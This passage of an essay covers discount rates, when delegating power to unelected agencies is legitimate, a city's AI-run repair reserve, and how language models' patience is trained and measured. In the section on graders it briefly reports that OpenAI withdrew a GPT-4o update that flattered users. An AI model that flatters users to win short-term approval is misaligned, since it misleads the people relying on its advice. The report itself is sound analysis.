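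Eleven people are too few to represent a discipline, particularly when many of their colleagues refused to give a number. The differences between the economists' and philosophers' inputs also cancel only if growth stays where it is. At growth of 1.6 per cent, both sets of medians give a discount rate of about 2.1 per cent. If growth stopped, the economists' inputs would give 0.5 per cent and the philosophers' almost zero. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, Stern's inputs would give −0.9 per cent, and losing a million in 100 years would count like losing about 2.5 million now. A delegate told only to use 2 per cent would keep using it in both cases, so it also needs the inputs, on which the experts disagree.

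### The official American rate

Official discount rates in the United States show that a principal can change its mind. Federal agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and the White House budget office tells them how to discount. Under its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, they used 7 per cent for effects on investment and 3 per cent for effects on consumption. In November 2023, after a public consultation and reviews by eight outside experts, the Biden administration replaced both with 2 per cent and set lower rates for effects after 2079.

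The new guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In January 2025 President Trump revoked it through an executive order on deregulation (EDGI, *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*), and the discount rates returned to 3 and 7 per cent. Susan Dudley, who once ran the office that reviews regulations, called the revocation "the right thing to do" (E&E News, *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*). In April 2025 the budget office's director also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal programmes (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

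A loss of a million in 100 years is worth about 138,000 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, 52,000 at 3 per cent and 1,150 at 7 per cent. The choice of rate is decisive in valuing climate damage. Nesje and colleagues note that when the first Trump administration raised the rate from 3 to 7 per cent, its estimate of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide fell to a seventh of the previous value.

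Both administrations could point to market data for their numbers, so this was not really a fight between ethics and markets. The 2 per cent rate reflected returns on government debt, and the 7 per cent rate reflected pre-tax returns on private capital. In January 2025, shortly before the 2 per cent rate was dropped, the same budget office put the real interest rate on 30-year Treasury bonds at 2.3 per cent (OMB 2025). An administration can choose the market whose rate suits its view of regulation.

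Agency officials had no say in the discount rate, which is part of their mandate. The president changed it twice in under 15 months without a vote in Congress. Rogoff's conservative central banker, by contrast, has her own preferences and keeps them when the government changes. A delegate that is patient only because it was instructed to be will become less patient if a later instruction sets a higher discount rate.

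### When the principals differ in patience

So far the principal has been a single party with one view, but most principals are groups. A proof mentioned in connection with budget rules shows that groups have an additional problem. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates it with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, and neither has present bias. They decide by adding their two valuations.

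Two people with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 choose the option with the higher sum of their discounted enjoyment. If each can have 10 units of enjoyment today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10 today, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are a day later, they plan to wait for the 15, because 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 is more than 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13. When tomorrow comes, they face the first choice again and break the plan by taking the 10.

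Constantine would always take the 10, while Patience would always wait. The couple switches because he discounts future payoffs more steeply than she does, so their decisions about the distant future mostly reflect her view and their immediate ones reflect both. Jackson and Yariv assume in their proof that no member decides alone, that the group respects unanimous wishes and that it judges its options the same way at every date. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because it can produce a cycle in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

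In a laboratory test, people chose on behalf of others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of those choosing were present-biased, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that a group can be consistent if its members' influence shifts over time. In the example, Constantine and Patience start with equal influence, but a day later his must be 0.5 for every 0.8 of hers. The couple then compares 13 with 13.35 on the day, as it did in advance, and keeps to the plan. After ten days Patience has 99 per cent of the influence.

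This sounds unfair to Constantine, but Millner and Heal give an example in which it seems right. A planner divides a fortune equally between twins, Ada and Bertha. Ada spends her half quickly and Bertha saves hers. If the planner came back after ten years and weighed the twins equally again, she would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share.

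They also think the laboratory test proved less than it seemed to, because the subjects chose only once. Nobody checked later whether they stuck to their plans.

The reply works less well for a country with an oil fund. The impatient citizens of 2060 did not benefit from the spending of 2026, so they have no reason to accept less influence because of it. Millner and Heal agree that each generation will probably decide anew how much weight to give each of its members, as Norway's parliament can do whenever it decides how much to withdraw. If so, the group remains present-biased, which is a good reason to consider a delegate.

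*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) provides the most direct support for a delegate more patient than its principals. Feng and Ke weaken the unanimity condition so that the planner has to share a preference only when everyone in every generation holds it. A planner can then use one constant discount rate without ignoring anybody. But they show that, over a long enough horizon, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual.

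If future people count at all, the planner has to be more patient than the people alive today. Suppose everybody has a discount factor of 0.8 and the planner uses 0.9. Of the planner's weight on the next period, 0.8 reflects how much people alive now care about it, and the other 0.1 is for the next generation in its own right. If the planner used 0.7, the next generation's own weight would have to be −0.1, and the planner would count satisfying that generation's wishes as a loss. How much more patient the planner should be depends on how much future people count, which Stern and his critics disagreed about.

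### What an AI developer would have to choose

A developer of an AI system that gives advice or spends money faces the same choice. Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether to buy a roof for 10,000 that lasts 15 years or one for 15,000 that lasts 30. The 30-year roof costs 5,000 more now and saves 10,000 in 15 years. At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, that saving is worth about 8,100 today, so she should buy the 30-year roof. At 5.5 per cent it is worth about 4,500, so she should buy the 15-year roof. Whichever roof the assistant recommends, it has used a discount rate, and researchers can measure that rate from such choices even if nobody set it explicitly.

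The developer could let the assistant infer the user's patience from her past behaviour, which applies the market camp's method to one person. This respects her as the principal, but her behaviour includes the present bias that she may want the assistant to correct. The inferred discount rate can also be absurdly high. The Americans who thought 300 tokens in 60 days as good as 150 in 30 days were in effect halving the value of a reward for each month of delay. At that rate, a million tokens in a year would be worth about 244 today, and it would not make sense for anyone to save for retirement.

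Pooling many users' choices would add another distortion. Jackson and Yariv warn that a researcher who fits one set of preferences to a mixed population will find present bias even if no individual has it. A default based on average behaviour could therefore build in a present bias that none of the users has.

A developer could instead choose a discount rate on ethical grounds, as Stern did when he argued that people's welfare shouldn't count for less because they are born later. That argument has little force when a homeowner asks an assistant whether to buy a cheap roof or a more durable one, because the same person pays and benefits. If she owes money on a credit card at 20 per cent, the cheaper roof is clearly better for her, and an assistant that recommended the durable one out of concern for the future would be giving bad advice. When a city asks the assistant about a sea wall, most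 of the people affected haven't been born and can't reveal their preferences, so the current residents' impatience has much less authority. Market rates seem better for the roof and an ethically chosen rate for the wall, so a single default would be wrong for one of them.

The assistant could also show the result at a low and a high rate, as American agencies do with 3 and 7 per cent, and let the user decide. This is honest and would help the homeowner, but it is less useful to someone who wanted a delegate because she doesn't trust her own choices between now and later. The default rate matters to her, and the developer can change it for all users at once, with even less formal process than the White House needed to change the agencies' rates.

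## When handing power to an unelected delegate is legitimate

A carefully chosen discount rate doesn't give a delegate the right to decide. After the Brexit vote in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to rise above the government's target. The Bank accepted the overshoot rather than raise interest rates to hold inflation down, arguing that raising them would have put about 250,000 more people out of work. Van ’t Klooster points out in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* that unelected officials routinely make choices of this kind.

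The most detailed tests for when unelected officials should have power come from Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, starts from what happens when policy fails. Voters angry with a government can vote it out and keep the system of government. They can't vote out a central banker, so after a bad enough failure they may turn against the system instead. Tucker considers an institution legitimate if people go on accepting its authority after its policies fail.

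### Tucker's tests

Expertise alone does not justify independence, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians, as Tucker argues in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (The Regulatory Review, 2018). He thinks the best reason to shield officials from politics is that politicians struggle to make promises that people believe. But governments have this problem in almost every area of policy, including taxes, so on its own it would justify delegating most of what they do.

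He therefore adds further conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from his book. A legislature should give power to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if all seven of these hold:

1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. The government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy.
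4. There is good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and experts outside the agency can judge its performance.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses or about society's values, or choices that shift political power.
6. The legislature is able to oversee how the agency does its job and, separately, whether the arrangement as a whole works.
7. Society can give officials enough esteem for reaching the goal that they want to reach it.

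Tucker also has rules for how to delegate power. Legislators should define the agency's purpose, powers and limits, and give it an objective that outsiders can monitor and the public can understand. If there are several objectives, they need a strict order of priority. The agency should not create criminal laws, impose ruinous fines or restrict personal freedom more than its objective requires. It must control its own policy instruments, and any power to override it should be written into the law and used openly. A committee whose members have one vote each should make the decisions. Members should serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill the committee with allies.

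The agency should publish the principles it will follow when it uses its discretion, and enough data for outsiders to check its forecasts. The law should settle in advance who may extend the agency's powers in an emergency. The agency should take on several missions only if they are closely connected, each meets the seven conditions, and combining them gives much better results. Each mission then needs its own committee, with most members sitting on that committee alone. Officials should stay out of public arguments outside their field.

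The scheme relies on the condition about esteem. Research that followed Kydland and Prescott mostly assumed that somebody would stick to the rule. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020) argues that officials will do so if they care more about being respected for delivering their mandate than about being popular this month. Other people must therefore be able to see whether they delivered it, as they can with an inflation target of 2 per cent. This is much harder when the objective is vague, such as an instruction to pursue "price stability and full employment over the medium to long term", or the requirement in American law that one energy regulator keep charges "just and reasonable". A vague objective also lets a president change policy by appointing people who interpret it as he does.

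Few agencies clearly meet every condition. Money and Banking finds the case for the Federal Reserve's independence compelling, but thinks its work on financial stability is much harder to monitor, because the law sets no measurable goal and much of the information about individual banks is confidential. Tucker objects to the American consumer finance bureau because it had vague objectives and a single director. Environmental policy fails the second condition because Americans disagree too much about its aims. The conditions can also favour more independence than an agency has. Tucker thinks securities regulators need more of it for their work on financial stability, because politicians may be happy to let a boom continue.

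### Which tasks suit politicians

Economists have approached the same question by comparing incentives. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, assume that a policy's result depends on the policymaker's ability and effort and on luck, and that outsiders see only the result. A politician wants a result just good enough to win re-election, while an appointed official wants to look as able as possible to her peers and future employers.

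Let $\sigma_\theta^2$ be the variance of ability and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of luck. If a unit of effort $a$ costs more the harder someone already works, at a total cost of $a^2/2$, and the rewards of both jobs are set to 1, effort is

$$a_{\text{official}} = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad a_{\text{politician}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}}$$

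Suppose the variance of luck is 1. For a simple task, where the variance of ability is only 0.25, the official's effort is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36. For a harder task, where the variance of ability is 1, the official's effort is 0.50 and the politician's is 0.28. When people differ widely in ability, a good result is better evidence of talent, so the official works harder to produce one. The politician works less because the election depends more on talent, which he cannot change, and extra effort is less likely to swing it.

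Alesina and Tabellini favour officials for difficult technical work. They prefer politicians where flexibility is valuable and time inconsistency is unlikely to matter, where a decision has to fit with other policies or compensate the people it harms, and where no vested interest has a large stake.

Alesina and Tabellini also find, more surprisingly, that voters who don't know whether they will be favored can be better off leaving redistribution to an unelected official. Suppose an average government would produce 30 units to share among three voters. A challenger whose plans nobody knows is then worth 10 to each of them. An incumbent can match that for two voters, and so keep his job, by producing only 20 and giving the third nothing. An official instructed to divide everything equally can't produce less by leaving a voter out. In India, an independent commission shares out federal revenue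 by criteria such as poverty. Alesina and Tabellini cite research that found its transfers fairer than those of a second commission that included politicians.

That seems to contradict Tucker's fifth condition. But the official in the model only follows an instruction to divide everything equally, and Tucker's main worry is an agency that decides for itself who gets what. In the model, redistribution also wins politicians elections, which explains why they keep control of tax and spending even if voters would gain from delegation. So the rarity of independent tax authorities is weak evidence that they would be a bad idea.

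Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, study officials who know which of two policies is better while the public has only a hunch. Let the hunch be right with probability $p$, and let an official share the public's aims with probability $s$. There are two decisions, one after the other. A referendum gets $2p$ of them right on average, and an official who never faces election gets $2s$. A politician who badly wants to stay in office does the popular thing first and what he likes after re-election, which gives $p+s$. One who cares more about the decision than the job gets $s\,[1+s+2p(1-s)]$, because his first choice helps voters decide whether to keep him. With $s$ at 0.7:

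| Who decides | Right decisions out of 2, if the hunch is right 60% of the time | If it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| An official who never faces election | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| A politician who mainly wants to stay in office | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| A politician who mainly cares about the decision | 1.44 | 1.53 |

Maskin and Tirole would assign technical questions, on which the public's intuition is poor, to an unelected official unless politicians care unusually strongly about the decision. They would leave familiar questions of value to voters, but favour the unelected official when a majority is likely to oppress a minority.

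The model assumes at first that voters learn nothing before the next election about whether the decision was right. If they are likely enough to find out in time, even a politician who only wants to keep his job chooses the better policy. Interest rates take a year or two to affect prices, while a neglected water main may last another 20 years, so elections discipline decisions about water mains much less than decisions about interest rates.

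### Agents and trustees

In 2001 the political scientist Giandomenico Majone distinguished two reasons for delegating, which require different kinds of delegate. A principal that lacks time or knowledge needs an agent, who does what the principal would have done and whom it can instruct, monitor and replace. A principal whose promises nobody believes needs a trustee. It transfers the power itself to the trustee, who is useful because she will refuse if the principal later asks her to break the plan. Norway's central bank is an agent when it invests the oil fund under the finance ministry's mandate, while the European Central Bank is a trustee when it sets interest rates. Rogoff's conservative central banker is also a trustee, but Walsh's central banker, who responds to payments from the government, is closer to an agent.

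A principal may need a trustee, unlike an ordinary agent, to disobey, so a trustee has to answer for something other than obedience. In Tucker's account, the agency answers to the legislature for how well it has pursued the objective, and legislators answer to voters for creating and keeping the arrangement. Legislators can answer for the arrangement only if they understand what they delegated. Tucker doubts that they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, which most formulas for setting interest rates use, but he expects they could explain why low and stable inflation is good. That is a reason to put the inflation target into law and let the central bank set the interest rate.

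The beneficiaries of a private trust can take a bad trustee to court. When a government delegates decisions about the distant future, many of the beneficiaries have not been born, so someone alive now has to hold the delegate to account on their behalf. That person may share the impatience that was the reason for delegating.

### Delegation as a government's own choice

The economist Paul Samuelson told Congress in 1964 that American life had no place for a central bank answerable only to its own discretion. Van ’t Klooster argues that a general ban on such delegation would be less democratic than it looks. Elected officials are too few to make every political choice, and they often have good reason to let someone with more time or knowledge decide. Above all, a ban would stop an elected government from using an independent central bank to pursue the aims voters chose it for.

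On his account, a government has to justify delegation by weighing the control it loses over the economy against the better monetary policy it may gain. The loss consists of the policies it would have chosen and now cannot, so it is small if the central bank does roughly what the government wanted in the long run. Elected governments are responsible for striking this balance and defending it to voters. This account is more permissive than Tucker's list because it does not rule out distributive choices in advance, but it gives the central bank no claim to independence once the justification no longer holds.

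Van ’t Klooster thinks the justification for delegating monetary policy no longer holds. Before 2008, central banks mostly moved one short-term interest rate to keep inflation low, and few people objected to that goal. After the financial crisis, the European Central Bank bought €185 billion of bonds from five struggling governments and wrote to heads of government with advice on labour law. By the end of 2018 it had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds, mostly public ones. It also bought the debt of particular companies, including oil and gas firms and the airline Ryanair, but no sustainable energy producers. A government with its own plans for energy or inequality could have used these tools quite differently, so it now gives up far more control by delegating them.

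Van 't Klooster also doubts that central bankers are especially good at their new tasks. At 20 central banks between 1950 and 2000, 47 per cent of board members had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy. Members who came from finance preferred higher interest rates than those who came from government. The mandate also restricts what board members can openly discuss, so a member worried about inequality has to present her concern as one about price stability. Van 't Klooster wants mandates that say how to weigh competing goals, a larger role for governments in choosing instruments, and a wider range of people on the boards.

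Summers made a related complaint in a 2017 exchange with Tucker. He thought central bank independence might no longer be justifiable in its current form, because inflation was too low and monetary policy had become more political. The point about inflation was soon out of date, since American inflation reached 9 per cent five years later, but the point about politics is harder to dismiss. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to give the economy enough help after 2008, because low interest rates were unpopular with voters who had savings. He also made a constitutional argument that a president or prime minister who controls the printing of money can reduce the real value of the public debt without asking the legislature for a tax. That is a good reason to keep control of money away from the executive, but it does little to justify letting a central bank choose between an airline's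 bonds and a wind farm's.

### Who pays, and who agreed?

Even ordinary interest-rate decisions create winners and losers. By one estimate that van ’t Klooster cites, raising the Federal Reserve's rate by one percentage point cuts industrial production by 4.3 per cent over two years and eventually leaves prices 6 per cent lower than they would have been. Bondholders gain from the lower prices. Borrowers are worse off, and so are workers who lose their jobs or settle for lower wages. For this reason, critics on the left have long argued that central bank independence serves the financial industry.

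The overall pattern is less clear than that suggests. Lower rates help owners by raising share prices and workers by raising employment. Van ’t Klooster himself says that conventional policy has no clear distributive pattern. High inflation also takes from some people and gives to others. So Tucker's fifth condition cannot rule out all distributive effects, because then no central bank would meet it. Tucker wants any major effects "cooked into the delegation", so that legislators accept them in advance and officials don't choose them later. Bond purchases largely failed this test, because hardly any legislator had considered them when writing the mandates, and they raise the price of assets owned mostly by the richest 5 per cent of households.

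A deeper objection is that the people a commitment binds are often not the people who made it. Jon Elster popularised Odysseus at the mast as a model for constitutions in a 1979 book. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdrew the comparison, citing a Norwegian historian's remark that in politics people want to bind others and never themselves. A party that expects to lose the next election, for example, has a motive to prevent the winners from changing its favourite policy.

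Governments sometimes delegate power to bind their successors rather than themselves, but not always. Britain's Labour Party gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, days after winning power, so it bound itself first. Tucker suggests that a left-wing party might do this because voters who worry about its record on inflation are more willing to elect it if it no longer controls interest rates. Labour's law also bound later governments.

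Jeremy Waldron's version of the objection, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), is harder to answer. He was writing mainly about constitutional rights. Odysseus knew in advance that the song would disturb his judgement, and afterwards he would agree that it had. But a later majority that wants to change a constitution may have thought carefully and reached a different view, in which case the earlier commitment keeps one side of a disagreement in charge.

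Waldron's argument is strong where people disagree about aims, and much weaker where they share an aim but keep failing to reach it. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain is the second kind of case, since everyone there would be better off if the government could keep its word. This difference is the best reason for Tucker's insistence on settled preferences. It also means that delegation can lose its legitimacy if the public stops agreeing on the aim, even when the agency has done nothing wrong.

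The Federal Reserve's legitimacy depends more on whether people today could change the arrangement than on whether they voted for the legislators who created it. Hardly anyone now alive did, but the same is true of most old laws. Tucker notes that American laws are hard to pass and then hard to repeal, so Congress leaving a law alone is only weak evidence that people consent to it.

### What delegation costs in accountability

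Mistakes take longer to correct when voters cannot remove the person making them. The European Central Bank chose its own inflation target and announced it by press release. From mid-2013 to late 2016, inflation in the euro area stayed below 1 per cent, about half the target or less, and no election could replace the people responsible. Because the target was published, the public could at least see the failure. Fixed terms set a date when outsiders can change course. Maskin and Tirole suggest setting their length by comparing the cost of training a newcomer with the risk of keeping a bad official too long. In practice, a central banker also needs a term long enough to outlast the next election.

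Delegation also makes it harder to know whom to blame. Alesina and Tabellini found that politicians who can choose what to delegate tend to hand over risky tasks, so that somebody else takes the blame, and keep the tasks that win votes or campaign money. Society would generally want them to delegate different tasks. Public hearings are the usual remedy, but they depend on a clear mandate. Tucker, in *Reputation and Accountability*, warns that without a clear objective an agency and its overseers may cooperate in "manufacturing a joint reputation", so that both look diligent and neither has to admit a failure.

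Successful agencies take on new roles. Van 't Klooster lists ten roles of the European Central Bank that could conflict with price stability, from supervising banks to monitoring governments' budgets. In a crisis, the bank may be the only institution able to act in time, which is why Tucker's principles require an agency to consult elected politicians before it uses its legal powers in ways nobody had imagined. He thinks the European Central Bank should have consulted them.

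The hardest harm to measure is that the public gets out of practice. In Maskin and Tirole's model, people's hunches are better on questions they have met often. If voters stop arguing about a subject because experts now decide it, their hunches should get worse. In the table above, a fall from 80 to 60 per cent changes the best choice from a referendum to an official or a politician. Delegation could then create the ignorance that seems to justify it. Maskin and Tirole do not make this argument, and nobody has measured the effect, but it is a reason for central bankers to publish their disagreements and use language that people outside finance can follow.

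A sunset clause, under which the agency's powers lapse unless the legislature renews them, forces legislators to debate whether the delegation is still justified. The First and Second Banks of the United States had 20-year charters, and Congress let the first one lapse in 1811. The Federal Reserve's regional banks also began with 20-year charters, until Congress made them permanent in 1927. But a promise of low inflation gives little assurance to someone buying a 30-year bond if the central bank's independence may lapse in three years. Renewing early would help. If a legislature grants 20 years and decides every ten years whether to grant another 20, the agency always has at least ten years left, and each generation of voters still gets to decide.

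### A city's repair reserve

Suppose a city has a reserve of 300 million for its water mains, drains and bridges, and the council tends to raid it before elections. The council considers handing the reserve to an AI system that would decide how much the city must pay in each year, when money may be withdrawn, and which repairs come first. The council could overrule the system only by a public vote. Tucker wrote his conditions for national agencies run by people, but most of them also apply to this system.

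| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specific goal | Pass | The council can set a minimum balance and a maximum share of mains past their rated life |
| Stable preferences, major cost | Pass | Few residents want burst mains, though they may disagree about the tax |
| Commitment problem | Pass | The council keeps breaking its own plan |
| Instruments that work, outside experts | Uncertain | Engineers can inspect the mains, but the system has no long record |
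| No big distributive choices | Fail as proposed | It would decide whose street comes first |
| Capable overseers | Uncertain | Part-time councillors would need an independent auditor |
| Esteem | Fail | The system has no career or professional standing to protect |

The distributive problem is easy to miss because the choices look technical. Two mains might each cost 2 million to replace. A burst under the business district would do 6 million of damage and cut off 1,000 residents, while a burst in a poorer district would do 4 million of damage and cut off 5,000. A system that minimises damage in money would start with the business district, but one that minimises the number of people cut off would start with the poorer district. The council can fix this by deciding in public how much weight each kind of harm gets. It should also set the discount rate, because that decides how much today's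 residents pay for later ones.

The system also breaks Tucker's rule that a committee should decide. A panel of residents and engineers could vote on unusual withdrawals, but this would return some power to the people who live in the city now. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the city in effect has a new delegate whom nobody appointed. Tucker's ban on appointments by a single politician suggests that the council and the auditor should both have to approve the change.

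With those changes, the city could legitimately give the system the narrow job of a trustee, setting the yearly payment and refusing withdrawals outside the published purposes. To choose which streets to repair, the council mainly needs engineering knowledge, so the system should publish a ranked list and leave the vote to councillors.

The system's lack of a reputation to lose is harder to fix. The city could name an official to answer for the system at hearings, and her reputation would be at stake, but she would be answering for decisions she didn't make. If the city let her stop the system whenever she disagreed with it, she would become the delegate, and the council could pressure her before the next election.

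## How an AI system's horizon is set and measured

A city that puts an AI system in charge of its repair reserve needs the system to give weight to the state of the water mains in 30 years. Developers have no single setting for how much weight a system gives the future. They can influence it through training, written guidance and what the system keeps in memory, and then they have to test the result.

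### Discounting during training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. A discount factor, usually written $\gamma$, decides how much credit an action gets for rewards that arrive later. Training favours whatever raises

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which engineers call the effective horizon. It is 100 steps if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 1,000 steps if $\gamma$ is 0.999. Later rewards still count for something, since a reward exactly at the effective horizon keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

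Suppose a system can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it does better to wait if the delay is at most 68 steps, and with 0.999 the limit is 692. How long these delays last in real time depends on the length of a step. A discount factor of 0.999 gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and nearly three years for a system that makes one decision a day.

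The discount rate here is constant, so by Strotz's result a system that maximised this sum perfectly would stick to its plans. If a trained system shows present bias, the bias probably has another source, such as the human writing it learned from.

Developers also divide training into episodes, such as one game, one coding task or one conversation. Rewards after the end of an episode don't count, so if an episode lasts 200 steps, a fault that appears at step 300 does not lower the system's total reward, even with a $\gamma$ of 1. In that episode, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the total weight on rewards from about 87 steps to 181, and no $\gamma$ up to 1 can raise it above 200. Language models often train with a $\gamma$ at or near 1, so the end of the episode limits their horizon. Longer episodes cost more to run and make it harder to tell which action led to a reward.

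The discount factor $\gamma$ does not determine what a language model will choose when someone asks whether to take 100 now or 120 in a year, because it applies to steps within an episode, not to years in a person's life. Two developers could use the same $\gamma$ and end up with models that give very different financial advice.

### Graders, guidance and memory

Most requests to a language model don't come with a score, as games do, so the reward comes from graders, who may be people or other AI models. A grader usually judges an answer soon after reading it, so an answer that merely pleases can score as high as one that turns out well a year later. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and explained that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. A developer can ask graders to imagine the user a year from now, but the reward then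 depends on the grader's guess about the outcome. Waiting for the real outcome is slow and produces far fewer examples.

Developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests. It accepts a user's reliance on the model if she would endorse it on reflection, a standard close to O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run perspective. It also warns against paternalism. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told the assistant to point out briefly when a request seemed to conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, and then in most cases to accept her decision.

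An assistant that objects once and then complies has, in Lohmann's terms, an override cost of zero. Both companies have good reasons to design assistants this way, since an assistant used by millions of people will often be wrong about what is good for them. But someone who wants an agent that can refuse her has to rely on a feature of the product built around the model, such as a delay before money is released.

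The remaining way to change an assistant's horizon is to give it memory. An assistant that starts every conversation afresh has no record on Friday of what its user asked for on Monday. Memory gives it something like long tenure, because it can then follow a plan across months and identify which promises it has broken. Memory doesn't make the assistant patient, since one with perfect records could still recommend spending money now instead of saving it.

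Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, goes further and treats memory as a way of setting an agent's discount factor. In his model, an agent that expects to continue in its job has something to lose by working badly, and replacing it reduces its discount factor to zero. Similarly, Barro and Gordon's official becomes less patient as her chance of dismissal rises. The better the principal can verify results, the less patience the agent needs. The argument so far rests on theory and on a simulation in which the programmer decided how agents respond. Nobody has shown that a real language model works harder because it will remain in use.

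### Appointment and contract

Rewards in training resemble Walsh's contract because they depend on results. But they stop when training stops, leaving the system with a changed disposition. For the user, training is more like Rogoff's appointment of a central banker, because the user chooses among systems whose dispositions developers have already shaped. The counterpart of a contract is whatever the principal attaches to the system's work in use, such as instructions or permissions that depend on results.

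| Lever | What it changes | Closest counterpart in economics |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor in training | Credit for later rewards within an episode | The banker's patience |
| Episode length | When rewards stop counting | A known last day in office |
| Graders | Which behaviour earns reward | Whoever picks the banker |
| Written guidance used in training | The system's general dispositions | A mandate the banker has made her own |
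| Instructions in use | What the system should do this time | A contract the principal can rewrite |
| Memory between sessions | Knowledge of earlier plans and promises | Long tenure |

There is some evidence that developers can give a model the preferences they choose. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments then matched those targets with high precision. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes similar training of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose agreement with the majority of a simulated citizens' assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Neither study was about patience, but there is no obvious reason why patience should be much harder to train than risk aversion.

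The evidence for contracts is weaker. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, Su found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. Walsh's contract likewise fails with a banker who doesn't care about her pay. Deciding how much computing power and other resources to give each task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost, probably because more computing helps a model whatever its incentives are.

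### How patient are language models?

Most tests copy experiments on people and give the model a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later. In an early example, *LLM economicus?* (2024), all the models tested discounted more steeply than people over delays of one month to 50 years.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the reverse with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. The questionnaire assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum $x$ that is $d$ days away is worth

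$$\frac{x}{1+kd}$$

and a higher $k$ means more impatience. Earlier research had put $k$ at 0.013 for ordinary people and 0.025 for heroin patients. A Claude model and a Gemini model both came out at 0.0016, and a small open model, Qwen3-4B, at 0.0025. At these values, 100 dollars in 180 days is worth about 30 dollars today to the ordinary person and about 78 to Claude or Gemini.

The models look very patient only when compared with people. A model that values 100 dollars in 180 days at 78 dollars today has a yearly discount rate of about 67 per cent, far above the 1.4 and 5.5 per cent that Stern and Nordhaus used in their debate over climate policy. Small sums and short delays make people look impatient in such questionnaires, and may have the same effect on models trained on what people write.

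Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen3-4B, with a second method, raising or lowering the later sum until its choice changed. The median $k$ was 0.018, seven times its score on the questionnaire, which makes the model slightly more impatient than people. When the model reasoned step by step first, they found a switching point in only 10 of the 27 questions. In one of the others, it preferred 31 dollars today to 620 dollars in a week. In another test, with the model playing a heroin patient, it chose 47 dollars today over 924 dollars in 160 days but chose to wait for 925, and gave nearly the same explanation both times.

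### Do they discount consistently?

*Utility Engineering* fitted two discount curves to each model's choices between money now and money later, one with a constant discount rate and one hyperbolic. GPT-4o's choices followed the hyperbolic curve closely, and the hyperbolic fit was generally better for larger models than for smaller ones. The paper treats this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

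For a delegate, hyperbolic discounting is bad news, because it reverses plans just as present bias does. With an invented $k$ of 0.1 a month, a delegate asked a year ahead would plan to wait three months for 125 instead of taking 100, and would then take the 100 when the year was up. A user who hired it to cure her present bias would get a delegate with much the same problem. (The curve alone doesn't prove that GPT-4o would behave this way. Someone would have to ask it about the same dates again as they drew near.)

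These results exclude models whose answers produced no consistent curve, and such models may be common. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several open models choices such as 11 dollars today or 25 in a week, with delays of up to 180 days. Anyone who discounts should ask for a larger premium for a longer wait, but of the models tested, only Qwen3-8B clearly showed this pattern. Qwen3-4B's fitted pattern was the reverse, with longer delays needing less compensation. When allowed to reason first, the same model chose between gambles almost as a perfect calculator would, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation.

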